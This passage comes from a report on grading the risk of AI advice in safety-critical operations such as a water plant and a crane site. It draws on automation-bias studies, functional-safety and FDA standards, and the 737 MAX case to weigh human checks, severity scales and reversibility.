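People would make some of the errors they share with an AI even without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations, some with a live AI assistant and some without. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses contained the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who never saw it.

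The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study neither establishes over-reliance nor rules it out. The unassisted doctors had no reference works, which favours the assistant, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The 38.8% still suggests that people and models find the same cases hard. At the plant, a river in flood is difficult for both the assistant and the operator, so the check is weakest when the advice is most likely to be wrong.

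Routine practice may be less worrying than experiments with planted errors suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of chatbot-assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones. This is evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

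There is less evidence on control rooms. In simulated control-room work, decision support can improve operators' performance and reduce their workload, but operators may become less aware of the plant's state as they come to depend on the support. Experiments with supervisory control tasks also found complacency and automation bias regardless of how much the aid automated, so these problems can occur even when an aid leaves more of the work to people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so a plant can't assume that a rate measured in a hospital applies to its own operators.

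Interface design may make a human check more reliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and planted errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested the two cues together, so it does not show which one helped, and the other models may share the first one's mistakes. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

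Classification depends on how much risk the check removes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who started out right resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. A check that fails 35% of the time reduces the rate of accepted errors by a factor of slightly less than three. This overstates the reduction because it leaves out physicians who started with the wrong answer. Smith's nominal operator failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would imply a factor of 1,000.

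### The credit for answering an alarm

Process engineers have long quantified human reliability. In layer of protection analysis, they list the independent barriers between a fault and an accident and multiply the probabilities that each one fails. An operator who answers an alarm can count as a barrier, usually with a failure probability of 1 in 10. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, likewise limits the risk reduction claimed for an ordinary control system and its alarms, when used as a protection layer, to a factor of ten. The alarm guide EEMUA 191 advises against claiming a failure probability below 1 in 100 for any operator action, however simple.

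The factor of ten applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, and the operator has a clear signal and a simple written response they have been trained in. The operator must also be able to notice, decide and act within the process safety time, with some margin. A common rule of thumb is to allow at least ten minutes from the alarm for an action in the control room, and more if somebody has to walk to a valve.

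Checking advice is harder than answering an alarm because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a bad setpoint looks like the thirty good ones before it. Alarms credited with reducing risk should also be rare. A tenfold risk reduction is therefore better treated as the upper limit for a human check on AI advice than as a starting point.

Suppose again that the assistant gets 1 setpoint in 10,000 wrong, or about 3.5 a year. If the human check reduces errors by the full factor of ten, the operator would enter a wrong setpoint about every three years. If the check fails 35% of the time, as in the dermatology study, the operator would enter one slightly more than once a year.

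### Controllability in cars

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, explicitly lets an assumed human response lower a hazard's class. It grades each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (how well the driver or others on the road can avoid the harm). Together, the three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The last column below shows the resulting level for the worst severity and the highest exposure.

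| Grade | Meaning | Share of people who can avoid the harm | Resulting ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

If all 20 test drivers avoid the harm, the result supports a true avoidance rate of at least about 86% at 95% confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Supporting a 90% threshold would take 29 successes in a row, and a 99% threshold would take 299. Teams can rarely run 299 trials for one hazard, so they rely on expert judgement for many controllability grades.

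Wrong advice would rate poorly on this scale. Overall resistance in Chanda and colleagues' study was 65%, which falls in C3. Resistance to answers without a supportive-looking citation was 92%, which would just reach C2, but the confidence interval extends down to 79%, so C3 remains possible. A driver can also feel the car pull to one side, while the reader of a recommendation gets no such signal.

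### The FDA's test for advice to clinicians

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026; version of 29 January), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

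FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating the intended user and purpose, listing the input data the software needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should also show gaps such as missing or corrupted data. Software that advises patients or carers instead of professionals remains a device, which fits the premise that the person checking a recommendation must be able to judge it.

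FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Until January 2026, this limit belonged to the third criterion, which concerns whether the software merely supports a decision. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff confirmed that the limit now counts only under the fourth. The new placement makes more sense, since a lack of time undermines the review whatever form the advice takes.

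In FDA's examples, a general prediction of future cardiovascular events can meet the fourth criterion, but a prediction for the next 24 hours does not. Similarly, care advice for chronic back pain can meet it, but advice for acute back pain after an injury does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds that the overall approach to time-critical decisions is unchanged and notes that FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical. The 24-hour example suggests that the term covers far more than emergencies measured in minutes.

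FDA does not regulate waterworks, but the same reasoning applies. Output C would fail because it leaves only a few minutes for a human check. The draft trip limit (output D) could pass if the assistant shows which design data it used.

The test gives weaker evidence of whether people reject wrong advice, because it concerns what the developer intends and displays. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians could see the cited sources, which sometimes made a wrong answer more persuasive. A real check requires a basis that users can review and evidence that they can use it to catch errors.

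### MCAS, a hazard graded on the pilots' reaction

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how assuming a human response can weaken the rest of a design. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS was conventional software that acted automatically, so the case concerns how much a design can rely on people to respond, not the quality of AI advice.

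Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the control column and trim switches, and if necessary cut power to the stabiliser motor, following a procedure they already knew. Based on regulatory guidance, Boeing also assumed that they would begin to react within about four seconds. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

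A faulty sensor triggered the system on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement alone, without simulating the sensor fault that caused it. The fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots had to find the cause amid all of these.

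Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that the assumptions had helped make reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

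Counting on the pilots to respond thus lowered the grade, and the lower grade allowed a design in which one sensor fault could both cause the hazard and confuse the people meant to stop it. The water plant has the same weakness because it relies on a single analyser. The Ethiopian crew recognised the problem and cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand.

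### Conditions for giving credit

An organisation can reasonably let a human check lower the influence of an output type if it can show all of the following:

- The person has evidence that neither the assistant nor its data sources supply, and no single fault can corrupt both the advice and that evidence.
- A full check fits into the time available on the busiest credible shift, alarms included.
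- The person regularly does the task without the assistant and has the authority to refuse its advice.
- Refusing is physically possible and leaves the plant in a safe state.
- The organisation has planted wrong but plausible advice, without announcing when, and people have caught it often enough. To claim a factor of ten, this means about 29 catches in a row.

The planted errors should include recommendations that are wrong in the less obvious direction, such as a dose that is slightly too low. They should also be rare, because people who seldom find an error tend to stop looking. In the trials with clinicians, up to half of the recommendations were wrong, whereas an operator at the plant might see one wrong setpoint in a year. Tests before deployment can't reproduce the effect of such long gaps between errors, so the organisation also has to monitor how often people override the advice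 once the system is live.

A check that meets these conditions justifies lowering influence by at most one grade. The evidence supports a factor of about ten under good conditions, but it does not support treating a dangerous output as harmless.

At the plant, the advice to postpone maintenance (output B) is the best candidate for a lower class. The planner has several days to check it and can compare the analyser with weekly hand samples, which don't depend on it. The engineer has even more time to check the draft trip limit (output D), but the trip history behind it was recorded through the same analyser, so the engineer would need hand samples from the days of the supposedly false trips. The human check on output C doesn't currently justify a lower class. A second analyser that the assistant can't read would provide independent evidence, and making recommendations every two hours instead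 of every fifteen minutes would reduce the checks per shift from 32 to four.

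## Grading severity

The severity grade measures how much harm an output type could do if nobody caught an error in it. To assign the grade, an assessor lists the ways that type of output can fail and traces each failure to its worst credible outcome, which is the worst that physics and the site's design allow when safeguards are ignored. The most severe of these outcomes determines the grade.

### A crane and six failures

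Suppose a building site uses an AI assistant to plan lifts with a mobile crane (all figures invented). Before each lift, the assistant displays a maximum radius, the furthest the load may hang from the crane's centre. A load further out has more leverage to tip the crane. The crane's limit is 12 tonnes at 10 metres, 8 at 15 and 5 at its full reach of 20, and it tips if the load exceeds the limit by about a third. The next load is an 8-tonne concrete panel, so the correct maximum radius is 15 metres. Scaffolders are working within reach of the boom.

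The Department of Defense asks analysts to consider functions that are lost, degraded or faulty, or that happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order. A reader can also misunderstand advice or apply it to the wrong thing.

| Failure | What happens on site | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, too far (20 m) | The panel exceeds the limit by 60% | The crane tips onto the scaffold and kills several people |
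| Wrong, too near (10 m) | The crew moves the crane closer, beside a trench | The ground gives way and the crane tips, with several deaths |
| Missing | The panel stays on the ground while someone works out the radius by hand | Half a day's delay |
| Late | A shorter radius for rising wind appears after the lift has begun, and the wind pushes the panel outwards | The crane tips, with several deaths |
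| Misread | The operator measures 15 m from the crane's support leg, so the panel hangs 19 m out, where the limit is about 5.6 tonnes | The crane tips, with several deaths |
| Right, wrong crane | The operator uses the radius for a larger crane nearby | The crane tips, with several deaths |

The severity of this output type is therefore several deaths. An overload cut-out on the crane wouldn't lower this grade, because severity is graded without counting safeguards. Five rows lead to the same grade, but they need different protection. The cut-out would stop the lift at 20 metres but wouldn't protect against the trench hazard. A reviewer could easily overlook that hazard because a shorter radius seems cautious. The consequences of the missing figure stay mild only while someone on site can still read the crane's load chart.

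Engineers sometimes use a longer list of prompts. The US road safety agency NHTSA analysed a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane by applying seven guidewords to each of the system's 24 functions: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked. For the function that calculates the steering correction, "locked" means that the output stays the same wherever the car is. On the building site, the equivalent is a screen that still shows the radius for the previous, lighter load.

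NHTSA's analysts found 153 malfunctions this way, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. None of the six malfunctions in data storage could. The analysts caution that the list isn't exhaustive and depends on the analyst's judgement.

### How far to follow a failure

With enough coincidences, almost any output could end in disaster, so the word "credible" needs a limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, lets engineers leave out a failure mode only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it wouldn't occur. They may not use probability calculations to reach that conclusion. Engineers need to combine aggravating factors only if they expect those factors to occur together. On a building site, this would mean considering a heavy panel in combination with a windy afternoon, but not with an earthquake.

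Too much detail causes the opposite error. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) apply the car industry's standard ISO 26262 to city buses and warn that a highly detailed situation can combine so many conditions that it looks very improbable and is rated too low. "A lift in gusty wind with two scaffolders on the third level" may happen once a year, but a lift with people within reach happens every day.

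### Four scales

Once the assessor knows the outcome, they grade it on a severity scale. MIL-STD-882E, the military standard discussed earlier, has four severity categories. An outcome qualifies for a category if it meets any one of the criteria in that category's row.

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
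| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness causing one or more lost work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

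Monetary loss covers more than broken equipment. The Department adds up repairs, environmental cleanup, liabilities, known fines and the cost of injury and illness.

The FAA grades "failure conditions", the states that one or more failures leave the aircraft and its crew in. A fifth grade, "no safety effect", ranks below the four in the table and covers failures that cause at most inconvenience.

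| Failure condition | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in capabilities or safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slight increase in workload |
| Major | Significant reduction | Physical distress, possibly including injuries | Discomfort or a significant increase in workload |
| Hazardous | Large reduction | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | So much distress or work that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely |
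| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Deaths or incapacitation |

The grade determines how rare the condition must be. A major condition may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

ISO 26262 has four severity classes, all about injury:

- S0: no injuries.
- S1: light and moderate injuries.
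- S2: severe and life-threatening injuries, with survival probable.
- S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries.

According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the examples for these classes draw on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade trauma, though the standard also permits other injury scales. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that contains the classes is still the published version, but ISO has marked it for revision.

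IEC 62304, the medical software standard, sorts software into three classes. In the Johner Institute's simplified wording, no injury is possible in class A, no serious injury in class B, and death or serious injury is possible in class C. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Software that the manufacturer hasn't classified is class C. An organisation could usefully copy that default for AI outputs, because it gives people who want a lower class a reason to do the analysis.

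### The same event on each scale

The scales differ most in how they grade damage that hurts nobody. The table applies each scale to five invented events, some well outside the field that scale was written for.

| Event | MIL-STD-882E | FAA | ISO 26262 | IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bystander dies | Catastrophic | Hazardous | S3 | C |
| Two bystanders die | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | S3 | C |
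| Two people with moderate injuries spend a night in hospital, miss a week of work and recover fully | Marginal | Major | S1 | B |
| A fire on the ground destroys $12 million of equipment and hurts nobody | Catastrophic | No grade for cost alone | S0 | A |
| A spill kills a river's fish, which return within two years | Critical | No grade | S0 | A |

The fire gets the top grade on one scale and the bottom grade on two others. A vendor's report that an output "has the lowest severity class" therefore tells the buyer little unless the buyer knows which scale the vendor used.

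Even organisations within the same military set different thresholds for severity. The Naval Safety Command puts an accident in Class A, its top class, if it causes at least $2.5 million of property damage. An accident that causes $3 million of damage is therefore Class A in the Navy but only "Critical" under MIL-STD-882E. The naval scheme classifies accidents that have already happened, which may explain some of the difference.

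The FAA's scale is the only one of the four on which lost safety margin and extra workload count as harm in themselves. This matters for output B, the advice to postpone calibrating the water plant's chlorine analyser, because a missed calibration makes nobody ill that day. An assessor could grade the lost margin directly on the FAA's scale, but on the other three has to trace the effects of the drifting analyser all the way to bad water, and may stop too early.

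MIL-STD-882E suits the plant best because it covers people, property and the environment, but its thresholds need care. If an overdose of chlorine made 5,000 customers ill for a few days, sent a handful to hospital and killed nobody, the event would be Critical by injury alone. If each illness cost an assumed $2,000 in treatment and lost work, the total would be $10 million and the event would become Catastrophic. A small waterworks might also go bankrupt over a loss that the Department would call Critical. The Department lets programmes tailor the definitions with formal approval, and the plant should likewise set its own money thresholds before it grades anything.

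### Starting from the unacceptable event

An assessor who works forward from outputs can grade only the outputs on the list. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method that runs the other way. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) is meant to protect power grids and other infrastructure against sabotage by hackers. Its users assume that a skilled attacker will eventually get in, and they concentrate on what that attacker must not be able to achieve. They work in four phases:

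1. Consequence prioritisation: managers and engineers list events that the organisation could not tolerate and rank them by criteria such as the area affected, duration, safety and cost.
2. System-of-systems analysis: they map the equipment, software, people, suppliers and documents that each event involves.
3. Consequence-based targeting: they work out, as an attacker would, which steps could bring the event about and what access and information those steps require.
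4. Mitigations and protections: they block those paths, preferably with engineering changes that no software can override.

A team can use the method for classification by replacing the attacker with a wrong AI output. For each step towards the event, the team asks what information someone would have to get wrong, and whether an AI system supplies that information.

At the water plant, the team might list three events: underdosed water reaches customers, overdosed water reaches customers, and chlorine gas escapes on site. The gas release doesn't involve outputs A to D. It could happen if a tanker driver connected the hose to the wrong tank, because hypochlorite gives off chlorine gas when it mixes with acid, and we can assume the plant keeps an acidic treatment chemical in the next tank. The driver relies on a delivery sheet drafted by an AI office assistant in the purchasing department.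 Reviewers of that product would have seen software that writes orders and letters, and would probably have given it the lowest class.

Working back from underdosed water reveals another output that could cause it. Chlorine needs time to kill pathogens, and a full storage tank provides about two hours. Suppose an energy-management tool recommends keeping the tank half full at night to save electricity. At the same flow, the water then stays in the tank for only about one hour. The tool's reviewer may have missed this risk because they were thinking about electricity bills and the recommendation doesn't mention chlorine.

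Idaho National Laboratory designed CCE for deliberate attacks, and a team can work back only from events it has thought of. CCE also takes many hours of experienced people's time, so it suits a short list of the worst events. It doesn't grade milder outputs, so the plant also needs the forward review. If the backward search keeps turning up outputs that the forward review missed, the inventory of AI products is probably incomplete.

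### The same error at many sites

The crane and plant examples each involve one site, but the ten waterworks in the earlier maintenance example share a model and can all receive the same bad advice. A faulty update could cause this overnight, as could a regional flood if the model handles muddy water badly.

Suppose the error puts two people in hospital at each of the ten waterworks, all 20 people recover, and each waterworks loses $1.5 million. Graded separately, each event is Critical because of its cost. Together, the events put 20 people in hospital and cost $15 million, which is Catastrophic, but an assessment of a single waterworks wouldn't show this.

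Aviation guidance covers a similar problem within one aircraft. The FAA warns that conditions that are individually minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic together when they have a common cause. It also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent. By that reasoning, ten copies of one model giving the same wrong advice are one failure. Extending this from an aircraft to a group of waterworks is an analogy, but the logic seems sound.

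Simultaneous errors can increase the expected harm even when the average number of errors stays the same. If each of the ten sites has one serious error every three years, the average is ten errors in three years whether they come separately or all on one night. The expected harm would also be the same if the harm at one site didn't depend on the others, but in practice a waterworks with unsafe water borrows tankers, laboratory time and staff from its neighbours. When all ten need help at once, a problem that would have lasted a day may last a week.

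The grade should therefore cover all the sites that could receive the same error at the same time. The vendor, or a company that owns several plants, is better placed to assign this grade than a single plant. A plant can at least ask how many others run the same version and whether they all update on the same night. Staggered updates would help, but they are a safeguard, so they don't lower the severity.

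### Does everything end up in the top class?

If assessors always grade by the worst outcome, they could give every output the top grade, which would make the grades useless. Becker and colleagues' bus study suggests that this needn't happen. They looked for the most stringent rating for each hazard in nine driving automation systems. Five systems had ratings up to ASIL C, three had only ASIL A, one fell below the scale, and none reached D, the highest. Unintended acceleration was rated C in adaptive cruise control, where the bus could hit a pedestrian at more than 30 miles per hour, but A in automated parking, where the bus moves slowly. ASILs also reflect exposure and controllability, so severity explains only part of the spread.

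Physical limits also restrict the harm that AI advice can cause. The crane can lift 5 tonnes at full reach. If the heaviest panel on the building site weighed 4 tonnes, a wrong radius could not overload the crane, though the trench would still need attention.

At the water plant, the pump's capacity and the tank's volume set the limits. Suppose the dose jumps from 2 to 20 milligrams per litre, the pump's maximum. If the tank mixes perfectly and the water uses up no chlorine, the concentration leaving the tank after time t is:

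C(t) = 2 + 18 × (1 − e^(−t/T))

Here T is the tank's volume divided by the flow, or two hours. After one wrong setpoint lasting 15 minutes, the concentration is about 4.1 milligrams per litre. If the wrong advice continues for two hours, it is about 13.4. The tank therefore reduces the effect of a single short error much more than that of a persistent one, such as a drifting analyser would cause. The result also depends on mixing, because if water moved through the tank without mixing, the 15-minute error would give customers 15 minutes of water at the full 20 milligrams per litre. Engineers can check which case is closer to the real tank by adding a harmless tracer and timing its arrival.

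A pump too small to exceed 4 milligrams per litre would rule out the severe overdose but not underdosing. In Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, contaminated water with too little chlorine made about 2,300 people ill and killed seven. Deaths are a credible outcome of prolonged underdosing at the plant, so the dosing setpoint (output C) stays Catastrophic.

The objection is partly right about this plant, because the other three outputs also stay in the top category. A shift summary can leave out falling chlorine, a postponed calibration can hide it, and a higher trip limit can allow the $10 million overdose. Any difference between the four outputs therefore has to come from influence. Severity still separates them from an assistant's other possible outputs. For instance, bad advice about when to collect dried sludge might cost $20,000 in overtime, which is Negligible.

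A physical limit can lower a grade only if no AI output can change it. The pump's capacity meets this condition because changing it means buying another pump. The tank's two-hour supply does not, as long as the energy tool can recommend running the tank half empty. The plant should either fix a minimum level or base the grade on one hour.

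## Grading reversibility and the time available

The severity grade describes what would happen if nobody intervened after a wrong output took effect. Intervention is often possible, so the reversibility grade records whether people or equipment could restore the earlier state, how fast and at what cost.

### Three questions in one word

Suppose bad advice leads a technician to open the drain valve on the plant's hypochlorite tank, and 2,000 litres run into the ground beside a stream (again, all figures are assumed). Someone who asks whether this is reversible could mean any of three things:

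- Can anyone undo the command? Yes, the technician can close the valve in seconds.
- Can anyone restore the physical state? Mostly. A tanker can refill the tank tomorrow, and a contractor can dig out the soil within a few weeks.
- Can anyone repair the harm? The stream may have fish again in two years, but a passer-by with chemical burns to the eyes may never see properly again.

A vendor who promises that "every action is reversible" may well mean only that the command can be reversed. All four of the plant's outputs are reversible in that sense. The incoming operator can correct the shift summary, the planner can rebook the calibration, the operator on duty can re-enter the old setpoint, and the engineer can restore the old trip limit. But any of the four could lead to harm that can't be repaired, because badly disinfected water can kill. It is therefore more useful to grade each output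 by whether the plant can correct the water before anyone drinks it.

Researchers make similar distinctions for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which its operators can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can restore only in part. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person acting must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider, such as a customer who has drunk the water, can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

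### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. A deviation is recoverable only if:

detection time + decision time + action time < process safety time

The action time includes any delay before the process responds. A reactor, for example, stays hot for a while after its cooling returns.

Engineers don't fully agree on when the time available starts and ends. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* gives the definition from the process industries' standard, in which the time runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a stricter definition from IEC 61508, in which the time ends at the last moment when a corrective action can still prevent the event.

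Deciding when the available time starts is harder. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, explained why in a podcast recorded in January 2025. Suppose the cooling pump on a chemical reactor fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while, then the reactor slowly warms, leaves its normal range and passes the trip point. The metal sleeve around the thermometer has to warm up too. All of this uses up process safety time before the shutdown system can act. The committee therefore planned a new term, maximum equipment response time, for the time that remains. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, also counts the available response time from the trip point.

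Wrong advice is worse in this respect because it often has no trip point. If nothing measures the deviation, detecting it can take as long as the process safety time or longer.

Engineers also disagree about how much margin to leave. In a note, InstMC, the British institute for measurement and control, reports a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time, but questions the basis for the rule. Marszal rejects it and wants only a response that is fast enough. His default is ten seconds in total: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve, since a valve moves about an inch per second. He may be right about equipment, whose speed engineers can specify. But people's response times vary much more, so leaving half the time as margin seems a reasonable minimum when the response depends on an operator.

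### A slow case and a fast one

At 2 a.m., the assistant recommends a dose of 0.2 milligrams per litre instead of 2, and the operator enters it. The overdose shutdown doesn't react to a low dose. If the water moves through the storage tank without mixing, the first underdosed water reaches customers at 4 a.m., so the process safety time is 120 minutes.

Restoring the old setpoint corrects only the water that passes the dosing point from then on. The underdosed water is already in the tank and still moving towards the town. To stop it, the operator has to close the tank's outlet and switch the town to a reserve supply. Suppose the operator notices the low reading after 15 minutes, needs 10 to decide and 20 to make the switch. That takes 45 minutes, which is well within the limit, so nobody drinks the underdosed water.

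The latest moment at which detection still helps is:

120 − 10 − 20 = 90 minutes after the wrong entry

An operator who notices the error at 3:15 can still protect every customer. By 3:45 it is too late to protect them all, and the delay alone has made the error irreversible, because the setpoint, the tank and the switch to the reserve supply are still the same.

Output B, the advice to postpone calibrating the chlorine analyser, can cause this delay. A drifting analyser can hide the low dose until the next weekly hand sample, up to seven days away, but plant staff needed to know within 90 minutes.

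EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short definition from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that a safety system should respond fast enough under worst-case conditions. The plant's worst case includes a half-full tank, which cuts the process safety time to 60 minutes and the deadline for useful detection to 30 minutes after the error. The operator's 45 minutes would still be just enough.

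For the fast case, suppose the assistant also recommends how quickly to close a motorised valve at the town end of a 2-kilometre water main. The right answer is 60 seconds, and the assistant recommends 3. Water flows through the main at 1.5 metres per second, and stopping it suddenly sends a pressure wave back up the pipe at about 1,000 metres per second. The wave needs 4 seconds to travel up the pipe and return, so a valve that closes in less time than that produces the full pressure rise:

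pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in flow speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 1.5 = 1.5 million pascals, or 15 bar

The main normally runs at 5 bar and bursts at 18. Closing the motorised valve raises the pressure to 20 bar, which bursts the pipe about 3 seconds after the valve starts to move. Even an operator who notices in two seconds, decides in two and presses the stop button in one would be two seconds too late. An automatic relief valve might open in time. The motorised valve is easy to reopen afterwards, but the pipe would still need repair.

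Quicker detection would help with the dose but not with the valve, where a person's check helps only if it happens before anyone acts on the advice.

### How existing schemes treat reversibility

Most schemes grade the harm, not the state of the process. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades severity as S1 (slight, normally reversible injury) or S2 (serious, normally irreversible injury or death). The severity grade, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the hazard together determine the performance level that the control system needs, from a (least demanding) to e. Moving from S1 to S2 raises the required level by two steps, whatever the other two factors are.

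IEC 62061, another machinery standard, divides severity further:

| Severity | Type of injury | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible | Needs first aid |
| 2 | Reversible | Needs a doctor |
| 3 | Irreversible | Broken limb, lost finger |
| 4 | Irreversible | Death, loss of an eye or arm |

Classing a broken leg as "irreversible" is partly a convention, since most broken legs heal. Neither standard covers whether the machine can return to its earlier state. The time available matters when judging separately whether a worker can avoid the harm, since a worker can step back from a slow press but not from a fast one.

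Governments have applied the idea to AI, though mainly for administrative decisions about benefits, permits and public services. In April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had four impact levels. The impacts of a Level I decision were often "reversible and brief". Level II impacts were likely reversible and short-term, Level III impacts were difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV impacts were "irreversible and perpetual". In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed adding reversibility to the description of each level's impacts, with Level I covering small, easily reversible and brief impacts.

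The guidance for the questionnaire that assigns these levels has also changed. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. In the version of 28 May 2026, the levels "also vary" with duration, reversibility, context and data.

The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* mentions reversibility in some descriptions of its five levels, which range from insignificant to severe, but has no separate entry for it. A minor loss of access to public services is limited and reversible, while a severe one is widespread, irreversible and ongoing. Severe environmental harm includes irreversible damage to ecosystems. Other descriptions refer instead to the effort needed to recover, such as whether staff can fix a problem quickly or it needs sweeping reforms.

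Both governments' scales combine size and permanence in a single grade, which makes them hard to apply when a harm is large but brief or permanent but trivial. For example, a city might lose all its water for six hours, or a clerk might shred the only copy of an old canteen menu. The assessor then has to grade the harm by either its size or its permanence and ignore the other.

### Whether reversibility needs its own grade

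The main argument against a separate grade for reversibility is double counting. Death and permanent disability are at the top of every severity scale partly because nobody can reverse them, and MIL-STD-882E already distinguishes reversible from irreversible environmental damage. If the plant gave underdosing the top severity grade because people could die, and then raised its class again because death is irreversible, it would count the same fact twice. A fire that destroyed $12 million of replaceable equipment would then be classed lower than underdosing only because of the scoring method.

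Assessors can also disagree about a separate grade. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft labels for AI agents' tools with one reviewer's ratings. The reviewer agreed with 75 of the 148 labels and gave a stricter rating in 67 of the other 73 cases. The reviewer was one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the result does not measure accuracy. But some of the differences came from questions that any plant would face, such as who can carry out the recovery.

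The argument for a separate grade is that severity does not include the time available to act. The wrong dose and the wrong valve timing could both reach the top severity category, since a burst main can let contaminated water in. But people have two hours to act after the wrong dose and no time after the wrong valve timing. An organisation that knew only the severity might rely on an alarm and an operator for both.

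This argument is stronger, provided that the grade has a narrow meaning. The organisation should leave the repair of harm to the severity grade, ignore whether someone can undo the command, and grade only whether anyone could restore a safe state before the harm occurs. Three grades are enough:

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable by people | A full human response takes less than half the process safety time | Dosing setpoint (C), with a full tank |
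| Recoverable by equipment only | An automatic device could act in time, but people couldn't | Closing time of the valve on the main |
| Unrecoverable | Nothing could act in time, or the output can itself delay the response | Postponed calibration (B), higher trip limit (D) |

Output C's grade depends on the tank level. When 120 minutes are available, a 45-minute response takes less than half the time. When the tank is half full, only 60 minutes are available, so the same response takes three quarters of the time and C drops to the middle grade. A fixed minimum tank level would prevent this.

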